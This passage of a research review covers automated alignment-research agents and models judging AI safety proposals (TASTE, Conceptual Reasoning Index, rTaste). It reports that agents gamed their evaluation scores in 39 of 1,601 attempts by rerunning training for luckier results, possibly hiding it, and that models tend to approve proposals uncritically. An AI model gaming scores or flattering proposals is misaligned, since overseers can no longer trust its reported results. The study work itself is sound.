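If a method raises a model's score from 60% to 80%, it has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents maximized the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. With two benchmarks, closing 64% of one gap and 4% of the other gives a geometric mean of only 16%, compared with an ordinary average of 34%. The evaluation also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

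For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on them. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

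Chen, Wen and Kirchner themselves point out that the comparison was far from equal. The human researchers couldn't see how their ideas scored and then improve them. The agents' result was also inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. This may be more because first attempts often fail than because the researchers lacked skill. Similarly, the follow-up by Si and colleagues found that models' ideas looked much better before anyone had tried them.

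In a fairer test of human guidance, agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 new runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Agents in both had read the same human-written research, so the result shows only that a person didn't need to pick the starting point.

The agents' ideas were also very uniform. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed a well-known paper by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which Shi and Haupt applied to simulated philosophers. The variety of methods stayed flat or narrowed slightly while the scores kept rising, so variety seems to matter much less when each idea gets a quick, informative test. In two extra runs, the agents could only use methods that another model judged novel. The winning methods scored at least as well as the usual method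 on the benchmarks, but in open-ended conversations one did much better and the other did worse.

Agents can also cheat to raise objective scores. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but agents that tried harder to hide it might have gone undetected.

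In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

The study never had its agents play named researchers, so it can't show that a persona would have made them worse. It does show that agents can produce useful alignment ideas without a persona when software can quickly measure whether an idea works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner limit their claims to failures where such measurement is possible. A proposal for overseeing an AI that knows more than its overseers has no benchmark to improve on, so someone still has to read it and judge whether it would work.

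## Simulated critics of AI safety research

Experienced readers of alignment proposals are scarce. A model playing the critic could help by pointing out flaws that the author can check, such as a missing control condition, or by picking the most worthwhile of several projects. Most of the evidence suggests that models are much better at finding flaws than at choosing between projects.

### Predicting which proposal researchers prefer

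*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. The test measures how faithfully models reproduce expert judgments, regardless of whether the preferred project would have succeeded. The models didn't play named critics or write reviews.

The researchers built the test as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 real proposals from Anthropic's research fellowship and worked out questions that might have motivated them. One asks why defenses do well on benchmarks for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads) but fail against new attacks.
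2. The same model wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions.
3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher). Four of them read each group of three proposals and stated how confident they were.
4. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their own scores.

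This took about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. Only 20 of the 1,071 scores were 5s, so the researchers were mostly choosing among mediocre proposals.

### How often the researchers agreed

Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two people in the other discussion pair:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
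|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The study's main result on agreement is a rise from 53% to 68%, which required both discussing the proposals and discarding judgments made without strong confidence. Discussion alone left overall agreement at about 50%. Among confident judgments, agreement was 59% without discussion and 68% with it, but this increase could easily be chance because the 68% comes from only 58 comparisons and has a standard error of about 6 points.

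For a typical pair of these proposals, one researcher's preference barely helps predict another's. A simulated critic that disagrees with one expert about such a pair therefore hasn't clearly failed.

To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals, and other researchers' scores agreed with the preferred answer 77% of the time.

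The 77% is a rough estimate. Few researchers had rated both proposals in a pair, so the comparison often combines scores from two people. Dropping a different set of pairs to enforce the limit could have given anything from 70% to 82%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so the benchmark is partly a test of predicting that person.

### Scores close to chance

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models with two prompts. The main prompt described the background of a group of researchers and asked the model to predict the verdict of one anonymous member. The other used the label "expert AI-alignment research mentor" and asked for the model's own judgment. Both included the instructions the human researchers had received.

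| Model | Predicting a researcher | Own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 60% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 47% |
| Average of all 19 models | 52% | 52% |

Asking a model to imagine a particular researcher made no difference on average. This is unsurprising, since the prompt did not include anything that distinguished that researcher from the others.

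Fable 5 had the highest score on the main prompt, but it may have been lucky. If a model guesses on 92 independent pairs, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 points. Fable 5 was therefore about two standard errors above chance. But if 19 models all guessed independently, the best of them would be expected to score about 60% too. The actual scores also had a standard deviation of about 5 points, roughly what guessing would produce.

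The true uncertainty is larger, because the pairs share proposals. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one of them can lose up to ten pairs, or 11 points. Without those four, Fable 5 scored 62% and the human figure fell to about 70%. That cuts the gap from 17 points to 8, though only 52 pairs remain.

There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved with more reasoning effort in both formats.

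The comparison with humans also favors the researchers, because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague while each model judged alone. The newest model tested came out in July 2026, so later models such as GPT-6 Astra might do better.

### Where the predictions went wrong

Some models' verdicts depended on which proposal came first. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order, Qwen3.7-Max changed its stated probability by 25 points on average. Rerunning the same prompt changed it by 16 points, which means much of the instability was unrelated to order. Fable 5's probability changed by only 4 points in either case. A user can guard against order effects by asking in both orders and ignoring any preference that reverses.

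Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its motivating question. They were instructed to ignore this, because all the proposals answered their questions well enough. When two proposals shared a question, 42% of the models' explanations still relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed.

Fable 5 chose correctly in only 31% of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised this to 47%, still no better than guessing. Other researchers agreed with the answers 82% of the time. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but an author with several ideas for solving the same problem would need this kind of comparison. Leaving the question out of the prompt would be easy to try.

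Baig and colleagues also gave the models examples of the researchers' actual scores and comments, which is the closest the study comes to building replicas. Average accuracy rose from 52% to 55%. Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%.

The models' explanations suggest that the examples didn't help more because the models often reduced them to crude rules about which techniques a researcher liked. In one explanation, a model described a researcher as marking down synthetic data and saving high scores for measurements on real software. This resembles the caricatures of demographic groups, but applied to one person's habits. A rule against synthetic data may fit a researcher's past scores without capturing the reasons for them, so it will fail on a proposal that uses such data for a good reason.

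Another analysis had five models say which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The table shows how these ratings correlated with the models' own overall preferences and with the researchers':

| Model's rating of | Correlation with its own preference | Correlation with researchers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

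The models preferred the proposals they judged important, but those judgments barely matched the researchers' choices. Their novelty ratings matched those choices better but had little influence on which proposals the models preferred. A user might therefore learn more by asking a model which of two proposals is more novel than by asking which is better. This needs testing on other proposals, since those written by a model may be unusually likely to lack originality.

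### Judging one argument at a time

Some criticism is hard to check no matter who makes it, but criticism of an experiment is often nearly as easy to verify as a task with a numerical result that anyone can check. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls such tasks "number-go-up", a term borrowed from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. For example, if a critic objects that a method only seems to reduce deception because the test questions were in the training data, the author can remove those questions and rerun the test.

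An objection that the method will stop working on much smarter models can't be tested yet, because those models don't exist. The author can only weigh the argument behind it, and a fluent bad argument can look a lot like a good one. frmsaul lists this among the problems that are hard to turn into a number, and adds that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if it has no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, but arguments can still help. They reason that people can often agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. For example, someone who accepts utilitarianism can still admit that an objection to it is strong.

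One dataset contains position texts on AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects, along with 951 critiques of them. Researchers rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several criteria, including centrality (how much the point it attacks matters to the position), strength (how well the attack succeeds) and overall quality.

One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

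1. Aunt Dahlia thinks that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because that premise only states what she believes. Three researchers gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised it as insightful. A better critique is that the second premise endorses her moral beliefs by calling all her beliefs true. The researchers gave that one between 0.95 and 1.

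Cooper and colleagues score a model by comparing how it and a human rank two critiques of the same text. If the human rated them 0.9 and 0.2, a model that reverses the order gets an error of 0.7, and one that rates them equally gets 0.35. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had an average error of 0.080, less than half the 0.173 for random ratings. Extra reasoning made little difference, possibly because developers mostly train reasoning on mathematics and code.

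On a different measure, which also counts errors in the individual ratings, GPT-5 was off by 0.208 on 209 critiques, and a second researcher was off by 0.139. Both comparisons used the main rater's scores, so they show how closely GPT-5 matched one person.

The researchers also agreed with each other much more than those in *TASTE* did. Four to six of them rated about 50 critiques, then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours. Only three large disagreements remained. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. But they were a small group with a shared rubric, and other raters might have agreed less.

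Two features of the dataset could make models look better than they are:

- Most of the critiques that models wrote are weak, and most of the long ones that the researchers wrote are strong. A model could therefore score fairly well by recognizing who wrote a critique.
- Models sometimes make a correct point by accident, then explain it in a way that shows they haven't understood it. A knowledgeable reader may fill in the good argument and give the model credit for it.

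Accidental points are less of a problem in brainstorming, because the author still ends up with a good objection.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 arguments, with two other tests. The arguments count for 60% of the index. A consistency test, which checks, for instance, that a model never rates A and B together as more likely than A alone, counts for 20%. Multiple-choice questions on decision theory make up the last 20%.

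According to Epoch AI, the score for the arguments is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. The highest realistic score on the whole index is therefore

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6. Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching the limit on the arguments around August 2027.

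Opus 5 also scored 51% on *TASTE* when predicting individual researchers. Judging an argument well may not help a model much in predicting which project a researcher would choose. But *TASTE* is small, and Opus 5 scored 62% when asked for its own judgment, so the contrast could also be noise.

The index tests how well models judge criticism, but not yet how well they write it. The dataset can be used to test writing by having one model write a new argument against a text and a second model rate it after seeing the rubric and the existing arguments with their human ratings. Cooper and colleagues report that these ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add the test to the index.

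### Finding flaws and setting priorities

Models show a similar gap in other fields between working on a question and choosing one. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Models may do better at choosing experiments when a task has a fixed score. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how efficiently a model's own experiments reach an expert's score on such a task. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses in which AI now exceeds a human expert baseline at directing its own research. With a fixed score, the model can see whether each experiment helped, but a proposal about AI systems that don't exist yet has no such score.

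*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on more open-ended work. Each model read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, it proposed five small experiments, predicted their outcomes and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, and three other model instances judged the results.

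About 24% of the completed experiments checked one of the paper's own claims, which is a testable form of criticism. One paper argued that its method was correct, and the four larger models all proposed checking that argument first. The models' predictions were also more accurate than a simple base rate.

Their rankings were less useful. A model's first choice matched the judges' favorite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the model had written first. The judges were also models, and *TASTE* gives little reason to trust models' views on which research is most valuable, so human judges might have rated the first choices higher or lower.

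There is less evidence on whole peer reviews. The academics who graded reviews by the heritage scholars' replicas judged how good the reviews were, not how closely they resembled the scholars' own. Kanke cites work by Ho and colleagues, who found that models strongly tend to say yes when asked whether a research proposal is sound.

If a model is biased toward approving proposals, its approval is very weak evidence that a proposal is sound. In a hypothetical set of 100 proposals, suppose 60 are sound, and a model approves 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones. It approves 89 proposals, of which 64% are sound, barely more than the original 60%. Of the 11 it rejects, 8 are unsound. With this bias, the model's objections would be more informative than its approvals.

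The disagreements between researchers in *TASTE* suggest where a simulated critic could help most. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 sort 129 of them by cause. In 17%, somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9%, somebody didn't know about earlier work. A model could help with both by quoting the relevant passage or naming the earlier paper, which the researchers could then check. But 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from different views on how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. A simulated critic can argue for one side of these disagreements, but its verdict wouldn't settle them.
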